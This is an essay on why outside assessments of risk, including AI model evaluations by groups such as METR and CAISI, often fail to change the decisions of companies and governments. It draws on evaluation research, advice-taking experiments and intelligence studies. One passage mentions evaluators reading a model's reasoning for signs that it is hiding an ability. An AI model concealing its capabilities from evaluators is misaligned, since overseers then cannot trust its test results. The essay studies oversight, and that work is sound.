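# Why outside assessments of AI risk often fail to change decisions

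## What counts as an outside assessment changing a decision?

An outside assessment is an analysis of risk by people who neither make the decision nor work for whoever makes it. Intelligence agencies partly fit this definition because they are inside government but outside the office that makes policy. Governments and AI companies receive many outside assessments from testing organisations, academics, forecasters and expert panels, and often decide as they would have anyway. Scholars of education and social programmes have worried since at least the 1960s that research goes unused, and much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from them.

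D.A.R.E. was a course in which uniformed American police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs, one hour a week. Between 60 and 80% of US school districts ran it. Randomized trials then found that children who took the course were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers than children who didn't. The districts kept offering it for years, according to *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on a talk by Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of how officials use research. Weiss treated the trials as good research that people found remarkably easy to ignore.

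The outside reviewers of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download, did better. Before releasing it, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to help with biological or cyber attacks. The company did the hostile retraining itself and asked outside experts to criticise its methods over several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that their advice changed the final procedure. The company also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. But nothing in the company's account suggests that the reviewers changed whether it released the model.

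### Uptake and influence

Uptake means the decision-maker reads, cites or discusses an assessment, whether or not anything changes. Influence means the decision differs from what it would have been without the assessment. Most of what an assessor can easily count (citations, briefings, a minister's thanks) is uptake at best, and some is only publicity. On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026), ran the same day. This coverage counts as uptake only once a decision-maker has noticed it.

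There is some reason to think such people do notice. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, Weiss argued that officials watch press coverage of research closely because they know everyone else in the argument has seen the same story and will ask them about it. But she opened the address by complaining that things usually go on much as they would have without the evaluation. Her complaint was about influence, and press coverage of an evaluation doesn't show that it had any.

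### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

People can use an assessment to make a particular choice (instrumental use), to change how they understand a problem (conceptual use), or to justify a choice they have already made (symbolic use). In *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, Alkin and King (2016) trace this distinction, often attributed to Weiss, to several researchers. Robert Rich separated instrumental from conceptual use in 1977, Karin Knorr described symbolic use in the same year, and Weiss developed the idea of conceptual use under the name "enlightenment".

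The gpt-oss review is a clear AI example of instrumental use. Another candidate is the work of CAISI, a US government testing body, which worked with OpenAI to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. Weiss thought such direct use was rare because many conditions have to coincide. She listed them in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to take it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Somebody must have worked out which information is missing. The research must supply it in terms that fit the choice, with clear and well-supported findings that arrive while the decision is still open, make sense to the people deciding and don't offend strong political interests. She added that the studies which do settle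 something directly usually settle a low-level, narrow question, and a change to OpenAI's retraining procedure fits that description.

Conceptual use is harder to identify. OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to test biological scenarios they had devised on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request, including harmful ones. The specialists scored how much the models would help an expert like themselves and how much they would help a novice. OpenAI included the scores in its overall assessment before release but doesn't name any decision that depended on them. The scores plausibly changed the company's understanding of where the danger lay. Weiss believed that most research works in this way. In a 1977 sentence that Conaway quotes, she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

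Knorr described two forms of symbolic use. An official may announce a study to look busy while putting off action, or may cite a study in public to support a decision made for other reasons. For AI, the obvious place to look for the second form is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests. OpenAI's cards include summaries of outside evaluations, and the company says that one aim of outside testing is to foster trust. Someone reading the card cannot tell whether the results could still have stopped the release. If they could, quoting the evaluations is an honest report of the evidence, but if the company had already decided to release the model, it is symbolic use.

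The researcher Pelz pointed out in 1978 another way these categories overlap. On his account, evidence is in conceptual use when it strengthens an official's own belief in a choice already made, and in symbolic use when the official shows the same evidence to a legislative committee. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. The same finding could be used conceptually, to reassure Anthropic's managers, or symbolically, if they showed it to a regulator.

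### Credible, relevant and fairly made

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international farm research and North Atlantic fisheries to explain why some assessments get used. They concluded that users must see an assessment as credible, salient and legitimate, and that one falling too low on any of these will fail however well it does on the others. An assessment is credible if users think it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice they are facing at the time. It is legitimate if they think the process was unbiased, fair and attentive to the concerns of the people affected. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the team made the claim more cautiously, writing that efforts are more likely to be effective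 when they raise all three qualities together.

The Global Biodiversity Assessment is their example of missing salience. It was meant for the governments that had joined the biodiversity convention, but they largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its scientists chose to ask. D.A.R.E. looks similar. Some of the school officials whom Weiss's team interviewed had never expected an hour a week to change what a teenager did five years later. They valued the course because pupils got to know a police officer. The trials measured drug use, which was not what those officials were deciding about.

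Making an assessment more relevant, credible or fair can weaken another of these qualities. Letting decision-makers help set the questions makes the answers more relevant but can raise suspicions of political influence on the science, while excluding them protects credibility but makes the answers less relevant. Including more parties to be fair can broaden the question so much that the assessment is of little use to any of them. These conflicts can be avoided. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a model of the local aquifer, while federal and university scientists kept control of the modelling and its peer review. Cash and colleagues judged that all parties could accept the result.

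The conflict remained unresolved in a recent AI case. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, which surely made the work more relevant to the company and probably more accurate. In return, Anthropic had a contractual right to redact the published report. It removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers outside the company have to take much of the argument for them on trust.

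The three qualities are better for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. Cash and colleagues say that there are minimum levels but not where those levels lie, so someone looking back at an ignored assessment can nearly always find a quality it lacked. An assessment can also be relevant without telling people what they want to hear. In the 1970s Weiss asked mental health officials, administrators and researchers to rate summaries of 50 studies. She expected them to favour findings that matched their beliefs, but they rated studies that challenged existing policy as more useful. However, she asked whether they would be likely to rely on a study if the issue came up, and people may not act the way they say they would.

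### Who decides, and who assesses

Companies and governments make the important decisions about AI. Companies decide what to train, how their own staff may use a model before the public sees it, and whether to release it. Governments decide what the law requires, who may have access to the most capable systems, and what restrictions to put on those systems. An assessment can be useful for one decision but not for another. Tests of a finished model can inform the decision to release it, but they come too late to affect the decision to train it. A legislature drafting a law about all large models may learn little from a report on a single one.

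Some of these decisions are recognizable as decisions only in hindsight. Weiss observed that people in many offices often take small steps, each ruling out some options, until together they have set a course of action. A laboratory could easily come to let AI agents do more and more of its work this way, without ever holding a meeting where an outside report could be considered.

Safety frameworks partly address this. They are AI companies' published policies on which risks they test for and how they will respond to the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual procedure in two steps. The company first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, a preset level of capability or risk that requires a specified action. If it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI-assisted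 research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A threshold like this gives an outside assessor a defined question to answer and a point at which the answer should affect the company's decision.

An evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or reviews its risk claims. METR has published evaluations since March 2023. It did most of them in partnership with the developer, but a few, such as those of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Government testers such as CAISI are outside the companies, but their role for their own government is closer to that of an intelligence agency.

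Company assessments take three main forms. In independent testing, evaluators apply their own methods to a model, often before release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some evaluators versions with and without safeguards, and let several read the model's written reasoning, which might reveal that it was hiding an ability. In a review of methods, outsiders check the company's own tests and argument without repeating the work. This suits experiments that few organisations outside the large laboratories could run, as with gpt-oss, but reviewers will not catch a mistake in how staff carried out a test. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and report how useful it was, as OpenAI's biology panel did.

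METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought a survey of how staff used the model gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A review of methods like this one can be right about the argument without changing the decision, since a badly argued conclusion may still be true.

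### The trouble with attributing influence

An outside assessment changes a decision if the decision would have been different without it, but nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Psychologists get around this in the laboratory by recording a person's estimate before and after advice, and they call the shift the weight of advice. But ministers and chief executives seldom write down what they would have done without the assessment.

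The later history of D.A.R.E. shows how hard it is to tell whether research changed a decision. About 12 years after the course went national, and eight years after the first negative results, Weiss's team found that many of the districts they interviewed were cutting it back or dropping it. She thought the research had finally influenced them. She also noted that teenage drug use no longer seemed the crisis it had been in the early 1980s, which would have made the course easier to drop whatever the trials had found. Anyone measuring the research's influence three years after the first negative results would have found none. At eight years, they would have had no good way to tell whether districts were dropping the course because of the research or because drug use seemed less urgent.

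The case of Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research is no easier to judge, although most of the steps are public. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a confidential version, which put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. On 5 November, it published its view that the July models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of Anthropic's filings for its share offering. An earlier one said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and one filed on 10 November said that it had.

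The five-day gap suggests influence, but Anthropic gave different grounds from METR's. It based its finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed in current models. The word "imminently" also suggests that Anthropic had already nearly reached that finding. The order of publication is weak evidence either way, because a company that redacts a report reads it before the public does, and Anthropic may also have known METR's findings when it wrote the earlier filing. METR may have hastened a declaration that was coming anyway, but the documents are nearly as consistent with no influence at all.

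When advice stays private, outsiders have even less evidence of whether it changed a decision. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these contracts, the testers' work product and the terms of the agreement are confidential, and testers must get written approval before they publish. An evaluator who talked a company out of a bad plan under such terms might be unable to prove it or even mention it. Some exchanges do leave a public record. METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix explaining how they differed.

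The people who know what happened have a stake in how they describe it. A company looks responsible when it says that outsiders shaped its tests, and the gpt-oss account comes from OpenAI. But a company might also prefer not to admit that an outsider found something its staff missed. Evaluators have reason to claim influence, because funders like to see it, and reason to keep quiet when a claim would embarrass a company whose models they hope to test again. Weiss noted that citing evaluations makes officials look like good decision-makers, which gives them a motive to credit research they barely used.

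Counting changed decisions would mislead even with perfect information, because an assessment that rightly confirms a decision changes nothing. Suppose a company is right to release nine of its ten models, its evaluator always spots the bad one, and the company always obeys. Only one assessment in ten will change a decision, even though the process works perfectly. A company that ignored its evaluator would make the same decisions about the nine good models, but it would respond differently to a bad result. One way to get evidence of how a company would respond is to ask it beforehand which result would stop a release. A published threshold at least puts an answer on record.

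## Do people discount analysis they did not help produce?

People usually give other people's estimates less weight than their own, and psychologists have measured roughly how much less. In the standard experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate of it, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser that the participant has moved:

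weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates to date 15 events from the previous 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then repeated each question, showing the student's answer next to one picked at random from 50 earlier answers by other people. Students earned about 30 US cents for every final answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. For example, a student who first said 1905, saw an adviser's answer of 1830 and settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of a possible 75 years, giving the advice a weight of 0.27. Moving halfway would have brought the student within two years of the correct date, 1869.

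The average weight given to advice in the experiment was also 0.27. All but two of the students averaged less than 0.5, the weight that treats both estimates equally, although the advisers were on average slightly more accurate than the students. Yaniv used the correct dates to calculate that the best weights would have averaged 0.44. The advice still cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to every weight, to bring the average up to 0.44, would have cut the error by only another 3 to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

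Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this pattern egocentric discounting. In their first study, 25 students gave advice about historical dates an average weight of 0.29, even though they saw the correct answer after each question and could track how good the advice was. Participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both. Advisers' reputations formed quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

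Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, found a somewhat higher average weight of 0.39 across 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants. They could not rule out that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, in which case the true average is lower. Participants gave advice a weight of 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested it would be good, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested the advice would be poor.

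Averages can also hide differences in how individuals respond to advice. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analyses more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments, separating the cases in which people ignored advice, adopted it outright or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some experiments people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it outright.

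### Why people stay close to their own estimates

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Someone who answered 1905 can recall something that makes that date plausible, but has no such reason for the adviser's 1830. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they have more reasons to recall. Yaniv's results fit this, since the half of his students with the more accurate first answers gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the other half. Bailey and colleagues note that Trouche and others questioned this account with a set of experiments in 2018.

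Overconfidence may also explain why people discount advice. People overestimate the chance that they are right, and Yaniv accepted that his students had probably done so. But he doubted that they were simply flattering themselves, because they gave more weight to advice when they knew less. Advice can also make overconfidence worse. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that when a good adviser mostly agrees with people, they hardly change their best guess but can become too sure of it. An outside review that agrees with a company might therefore leave its estimate unchanged and make its managers less inclined to keep checking.

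Status may matter too, since taking advice can mean conceding that somebody else knows better. Bailey and colleagues considered a version of this idea, that people in individualist cultures might resist advice to protect their autonomy and self-image, and found no such difference between countries. But this was a poor test of status, because most of the experiments were anonymous and nobody stood to lose face. Yaniv also noted that his students answered in private, never had to justify themselves and had no past mistakes to admit. He took this as evidence that such motives had not caused the discounting. Executives who have already announced a launch have all of these motives, so they could easily discount advice more than his students did.

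Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit that looks foolish only in a laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but that they have learned how to treat advice in a world where trusting too readily can do serious harm. An AI company may think that a safety nonprofit has reasons to sound alarmed, and a regulator may suspect an evaluator that depends on a company for access. Such suspicions can affect how much weight an assessment gets even when they are unfair.

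These explanations call for different remedies. A fuller report should help if managers discount an assessment because they can't see the reasoning, but it will probably do little if they distrust the assessor's motives. Intelligence agencies may have resisted crowd forecasts partly because they couldn't see the reasoning behind them.

Yaniv also found that people who know a subject well give less weight to advice the further it is from their own view. He gave 48 people advice that was near, middling or far from their first answers. The more knowledgeable half gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17, while the less knowledgeable half showed no clear pattern. In another experiment, with 76 people, he made up the advice by adding or subtracting a set number of years, and the more knowledgeable gave near advice a weight of 0.31 and far advice 0.23. He suggested that people who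 know a lot take a surprising estimate as a sign that the adviser is wrong, while people who know less doubt their own answer. A company generally knows its own model better than outsiders do, so if it behaves like Yaniv's more knowledgeable participants, it will give the most alarming assessments the least weight.

### A release decision

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 units to a company and that a disaster would cost 1,000, all of which the company counts as its own cost. Releasing is then right if the chance of disaster is below 1%, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. The company puts the chance at 0.3% and an outside assessor puts it at 2%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After reading the assessment, the company's estimate in per cent is 0.3 + 1.7 × the weight of advice.

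| Weight of advice | Where the weight comes from | Company's final estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Knowledgeable people given distant advice (Yaniv) | 0.59% | Release |
| 0.30 | Chosen for illustration | 0.81% | Release |
| 0.39 | Average across experiments (Bailey and colleagues) | 0.96% | Release |
| 0.41 | Weight needed to change the decision | 1.00% | Either |
| 0.48 | Advisers who seem to give good advice (Bailey and colleagues) | 1.12% | Hold |
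| 0.50 | Equal weight | 1.15% | Hold |

At a weight of 0.3, the company nearly triples its estimate of the risk but still releases the model. Its managers could truthfully say that they took the assessment seriously, but outsiders who saw only the release could not tell whether they had even opened the report. The assessment has had uptake, and perhaps conceptual use, but no influence on this decision.

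Yaniv's students, who were estimating the dates of historical events, lost little accuracy by giving advice too little weight. A small change in weight matters far more for this company because it has a cut-off at 1%, and the difference between a weight of 0.39 and one of 0.48 is enough to move its estimate across. In the experiments, advisers with a good description got about that much more weight than the average adviser. An assessor's reputation could therefore change the company's decision even if the evidence stayed the same.

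The average weight people give an assessment is also not enough to predict how many decisions it will change, because some people compromise between their own estimate and the assessor's, while others choose one. If a hundred companies in this position all gave the assessor a weight of 0.39, all of them would release. If 78 went halfway and 22 ignored the assessment, the average weight would still be 0.39, but 78 would hold.

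An assessor who expects the company to give their estimate a weight of 0.3 might be tempted to exaggerate, reporting a risk of 2.6% instead of 2% to stop the release. Exaggerating is a bad strategy if knowledgeable people give less weight to estimates that are further from their own. If the weight fell to 0.17, the assessor would have to report 4.4%, which is even further from the company's estimate. An assessor caught exaggerating could also lose a reputation that would be slow to rebuild.

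The company's decision could still be right. Giving both estimates equal weight makes sense when the two parties are about equally well informed and make different mistakes. But the company may know things that justify its 0.3%, or the assessor may have run better tests. If the true risk is 2%, releasing loses 10 units on average, but if it is 0.3%, holding gives up an average gain of 7. The case for giving the assessor's estimate more weight rests on experiments in which people discounted even advisers who were as accurate as they were.

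### Does a share in the forecast help?

In the experiments described so far, people discounted other people's estimates, but the researchers did not test whether they would have discounted them less after helping to make them. Some of the closest evidence comes from work on algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) started from the finding that people often refuse to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In three studies, they paid participants for accuracy and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could change its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when they could make only very limited changes.

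The finding is encouraging because giving people a little control reduced accuracy only slightly. If the company in the example accepted the assessor's 2% on condition that it could lower the figure by a tenth, it would end at 1.8% and hold the model. It would move further toward the assessor's figure than if it split the difference. But the participants in these studies had only their pay at stake, while a company with a launch date has a strong reason to lower the figure as far as it is allowed. If it could lower the figure by half or more, it would release the model.

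Being allowed to adjust a finished forecast is also a narrow form of participation. Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask people to choose the question or comment on a draft, as decision-makers do in co-production, where they help shape the assessment. The algorithm was also not a rival organisation that might criticise them in public. The studies are good evidence that people like some control over a forecast they are going to use, but weaker evidence that consulting a company on the design of an assessment will make it accept the result.

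### Field experiments with officials

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that economists ran with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. In one, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would help children in their own town. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial in exchange for lottery tickets that could win a trip to the United States. On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it on average, and moved them further when the trial was larger. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

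The other experiment measured whether mayors adopted a policy after hearing evidence for it. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several trials in which the letters had worked. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were using such letters. Attending the session raised a town's chance of using them by 10 percentage points. With 38% attendance, that implies an average increase of about 4 points across all the towns whose mayors were invited.

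These mayors had not helped to run the trials, so people don't have to take part in research to be influenced by it. It probably helped that someone brought the findings to the person who could act on them, and that letters are cheap to send. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the evidence itself changed what the mayors did. The session may have reminded mayors that tax letters existed, and a plain recommendation might have had the same effect.

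For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to ask 400 policymakers, practitioners and researchers to predict the effects of development programmes. They then showed them results from academic studies and asked again. The policymakers began more optimistic and more certain than the others, though they said they were less familiar with the programmes. Participants changed their predictions more in response to good news than bad, and took little account of how precise the results were. If AI executives react in the same way, an outside assessment that reports a low risk will change their views more than one that reports a high risk. They may also give little credit to an assessor who narrows a wide range of uncertainty.

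Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this preference for good news among Brazilian officials, nor did the officials on average favour results that fitted their existing beliefs. Their estimates on both points were imprecise. In the experiments reported in *Biased Policy Professionals*, staff of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry did show confirmation bias along ideological lines, though discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of their biases. The findings may differ because few mayors have an ideology about early-childhood programmes. Many people who make decisions about AI hold strong views about how dangerous it is, so the evidence on ideological bias may be the better guide to how they will treat an assessment.

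Officials also seem to favour local advice. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between imaginary programmes to raise school enrolment. They would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than the entire effect of most real programmes. They placed a similar value on a formal evaluation from their own country. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that decision-makers may prefer a less rigorous adviser they regard as local to an outside assessor.

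### When taking part was not enough

Taking part in research is not enough to make people use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that departments in 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Most trials compared versions of a letter or email meant, for example, to get residents to pay a bill on time. City staff helped to design the new versions, and the cities had dealt with political objections before the trials began. The results came from their own residents, and the changes cost little. Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department what it had sent out since its trial, and found that the cities had adopted the tested improvement after 27% of the trials.

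That rate is not unusual. DellaVigna and colleagues compare it with 41 development projects that received American aid, of which 24% reached more than a million people, and with 633 policy experiments in Chinese regions, of which 54% led to a national policy.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to which versions cities adopted. They adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had apparently made things worse. They adopted more of the versions with the largest effects (38% in the top third, 17% in the bottom third), but this difference could be due to chance. Cities were somewhat more likely to adopt a version if the city employee who had worked on the trial was still there (33% against 19%). DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have got by adopting everything that worked.

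Whether the city had already been sending a similar letter mattered far more. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 cases where the trial changed an existing communication, and kept the new communication in 6 of the 52 cases where the trial introduced one. That gap was 55 percentage points, while the academics and behavioural specialists whom the researchers had asked to predict the results expected 11.

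The researchers think the main cause of the gap is organizational inertia. Somebody already has the job of sending a monthly letter, and changing its wording is easy. A new letter needs somebody to take it on after the trial ends, and usually nobody did, so the city sent nothing. Money does not seem to explain the gap, because the gap was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. The gap also appeared between trials in the same city, so it does not come only from better-run cities having more existing letters. But the researchers did not decide at random which trials would use existing letters, and departments may have differed in unrecorded ways.

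DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. The employees rated leaders making the changes a priority above staff training, funding and logistical help, and they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders lowest. This suggests that repeating a study with a larger sample may do little to get its findings adopted.

Taking part in the research may still help, since DellaVigna and colleagues had no comparison group of cities that received the same findings without helping to produce them. But it was not enough, and whether the findings fit into an existing routine seems to have mattered more. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the research session had a larger effect in towns that were already sending taxpayers some communication, although they say other explanations are possible.

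The gpt-oss review, in which outside experts criticised OpenAI's hostile retraining of its own model, fits this pattern. OpenAI was already running the procedure that the reviewers asked it to change, so its staff could make the changes as they went. An assessor who recommends a new committee, or a pause that doesn't fit the release schedule, is asking for something closer to a new procedure. The company may agree with the recommendation but have nobody whose job is to carry it out.

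### How far these results apply to rare disasters

Bailey and colleagues found that when people knew nothing in particular about the adviser, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with one definite answer, but 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts. This should encourage assessors, because the chance of an AI disaster is clearly uncertain. At 0.55, the company in the example would end at 1.24% and hold back its model. But a poor sales forecast does limited damage, and nobody has measured how much weight executives give advice when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

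The laboratory questions also differ from a release decision. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) describes them as usually concerning things like calories, historical dates or distances between cities. One person answers alone, within minutes, and the adviser supplies a number. In a company, several people may each have a different first estimate, or perhaps nobody has written one down. The advice may be a long argument with no number, and Yaniv warned that his measure does not suit verbal advice.

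Even if the company does have a number, a weight of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for small risks as it does for dates. If people average the percentages, the midpoint between 0.3% and 2% is 1.15%. But people may think about very small risks in multiples. The midpoint would then be 0.77%, which is 2.6 times the company's figure and smaller than the assessor's by the same factor. In that case, the company would release its model after giving the two figures equal weight, and it would have to give the assessor's figure a weight of about 0.63 to change its decision. Experiments on distances and calories provide little evidence about how executives would average the two figures.

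The field experiments involved real decisions, but mostly cheap and reversible ones. A city that adopts an ineffective letter wastes some postage, while holding back an AI model could cost a company a great deal of money and let a competitor get ahead. High stakes could lead managers to study an outside assessment more carefully, or give them more reason to find fault with it. The evidence from mayors and city departments doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

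People also get little feedback on rare risks. Yaniv and Kleinberger's students could judge the advice because they saw the right answer after each question. Suppose the company releases ten models, each with the same, independent risk of disaster. If the company's estimate of 0.3% is right, the chance of no disaster across all ten is 97%. If the assessor's estimate of 2% is right, the chance is still 82%. The managers would probably take ten safe releases as proof that they were right to discount the warning, even though that record would be only slightly more likely under their estimate than under the assessor's.

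## Why do policymakers set intelligence analysis aside?

American intelligence agencies have most of what other outside assessors lack, including more than 100,000 staff, secret sources and a daily report for the president. They have been trying to get officials to use their analysis since the 1940s. Officials still set much of it aside, and intelligence officers have argued for decades about why.

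Most of the argument concerns the producer-consumer model, in which analysts (the producers) assess what is happening abroad and what may happen next, and officials (the consumers) decide what to do about it. The two groups work in separate organisations. Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, traces the model to two rules. Officials must not push analysts towards a conclusion, and analysts must not recommend policies. Gomez, who worked in and around US intelligence for more than 20 years, would like to relax the separation.

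### The case for distance and the case for closeness

Sherman Kent, a Yale professor who had served in wartime intelligence, made the classic case for keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers in 1949. He thought that analysts in a policy department would end up defending its policies. He and George Pettee, another early writer on intelligence, cited Second World War cases in which they believed military analysts had made mistakes because they worked too close to their commanders. Kent also drew on the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had argued in the 1920s for separating "the staff which executes from the staff which investigates".

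But Kent wrote that being too far from policymakers was a much greater danger for analysts than being too close. In *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, Kerbel and Olcott quote a letter he sent to the director of the CIA in 1948 about the office that wrote the agency's estimates. The office had no policy staff of its own to serve, and Kent feared that nobody would tell it what they needed. He suggested sending one of its officers to staff meetings of the National Security Council, where the White House coordinates foreign policy. The officer would learn exactly what officials wanted to know, and the officials might change their requests once they learned what the analysts could find out.

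Donald Russell, an assistant secretary of state, had already gone further by proposing to place intelligence staff where officials made decisions. He warned that researchers cut off from operations would produce theoretical judgements with little basis in reality. The State Department never properly carried out his plan, perhaps partly because a board chaired by Kent had undermined it.

Kerbel and Olcott say that the fear of analysts getting too close to policymakers came entirely from analysts. Gomez cites research from the 1950s suggesting that many officials shared this fear, because they expected anyone with a policy in mind to pick the facts that suited it. More recent officials seem less worried. Paul Miller, who worked on Afghanistan at the National Security Council, never heard a White House official complain that an analyst had strayed into policy. When Madeleine Albright was secretary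 of state, she asked the analyst Thomas Fingar what she should do about a problem in the Middle East. He said that he didn't do policy. She replied that she didn't do analysis, and asked again. After she told him that she wasn't promising to follow his advice, Fingar eventually suggested a course of action.

### Rival explanations

Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence, thinks analysts mostly repeat work that officials have already done. An official dealing with a foreign crisis forms a view of it from cables, newspapers and conversations with foreign counterparts. If the analysts agree with that view, their assessment is redundant. If they disagree, the official has the authority to decide and will usually prefer his or her own view. This can happen even when officials are open to advice. In the experiments on advice, people typically moved about a third of the way towards an adviser's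 opinion, and an official who did the same would often still make the same decision.

Mark Lowenthal, who later became a senior officer on the National Intelligence Council, blames a difference in culture between analysts and officials. *Bridging the Intelligence-Policy Divide* (Barry, Davis and colleagues) summarises his argument, which he called "tribal tongues". Analysts tend to treat an issue in abstract, scholarly terms, while officials want to do something about it. Analysts complain that officials ignore events abroad, and officials reply that analysts ignore events in Washington.

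Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, puts more emphasis on who gets blamed. In his *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, officials remind analysts that if a judgement proves wrong, the president will call in the official who relied on it, not the analyst who wrote it. Officials therefore insist on the last word about anything nobody can know for certain, such as what a foreign leader will do next, but seldom about established facts.

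Davis also thinks that the two professions treat odds differently. When analysts call something unlikely, they usually mean the odds are about three to one against it, and they move on to the next question. An official may think a one-in-four chance is well worth pursuing. Suppose an attack would cause 100 units of damage and a precaution costing 10 units would prevent it. The expected loss without the precaution is 25 units, so an official who fully accepts the analyst's estimate should still take the precaution, though to the analyst this can look like being ignored.

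Joshua Rovner (2012) considers some friction between analysts and officials normal, but says that relations become unhealthy when officials neglect intelligence or politicise it. Politicisation means distorting an assessment, or its presentation, to suit a policy. Officials who do this set aside the analysts' judgement but still want their endorsement, so they put pressure on the analysts or quote only the parts of an assessment that support their policy.

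If Lowenthal is right, officials who know the analysts' methods and meet them often should use their work more. Marrin's argument implies that officials will accept facts they can't get elsewhere but overrule judgements they feel able to make themselves. Davis would expect much the same, with the strongest resistance where a mistake would harm the official most.

### What users of intelligence report

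Surveys of officials suggest that they use intelligence more than analysts' complaints imply. In March 2023, Kurata and a colleague at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, sent a survey to 299 current and former national security officials, and 86 replied. Nearly three-quarters said they had read intelligence every day. About 57% said it had influenced their policy decisions frequently or every time, and 49% said it had improved the outcome that often. Fewer, 35%, said it had affected their day-to-day decisions that often.

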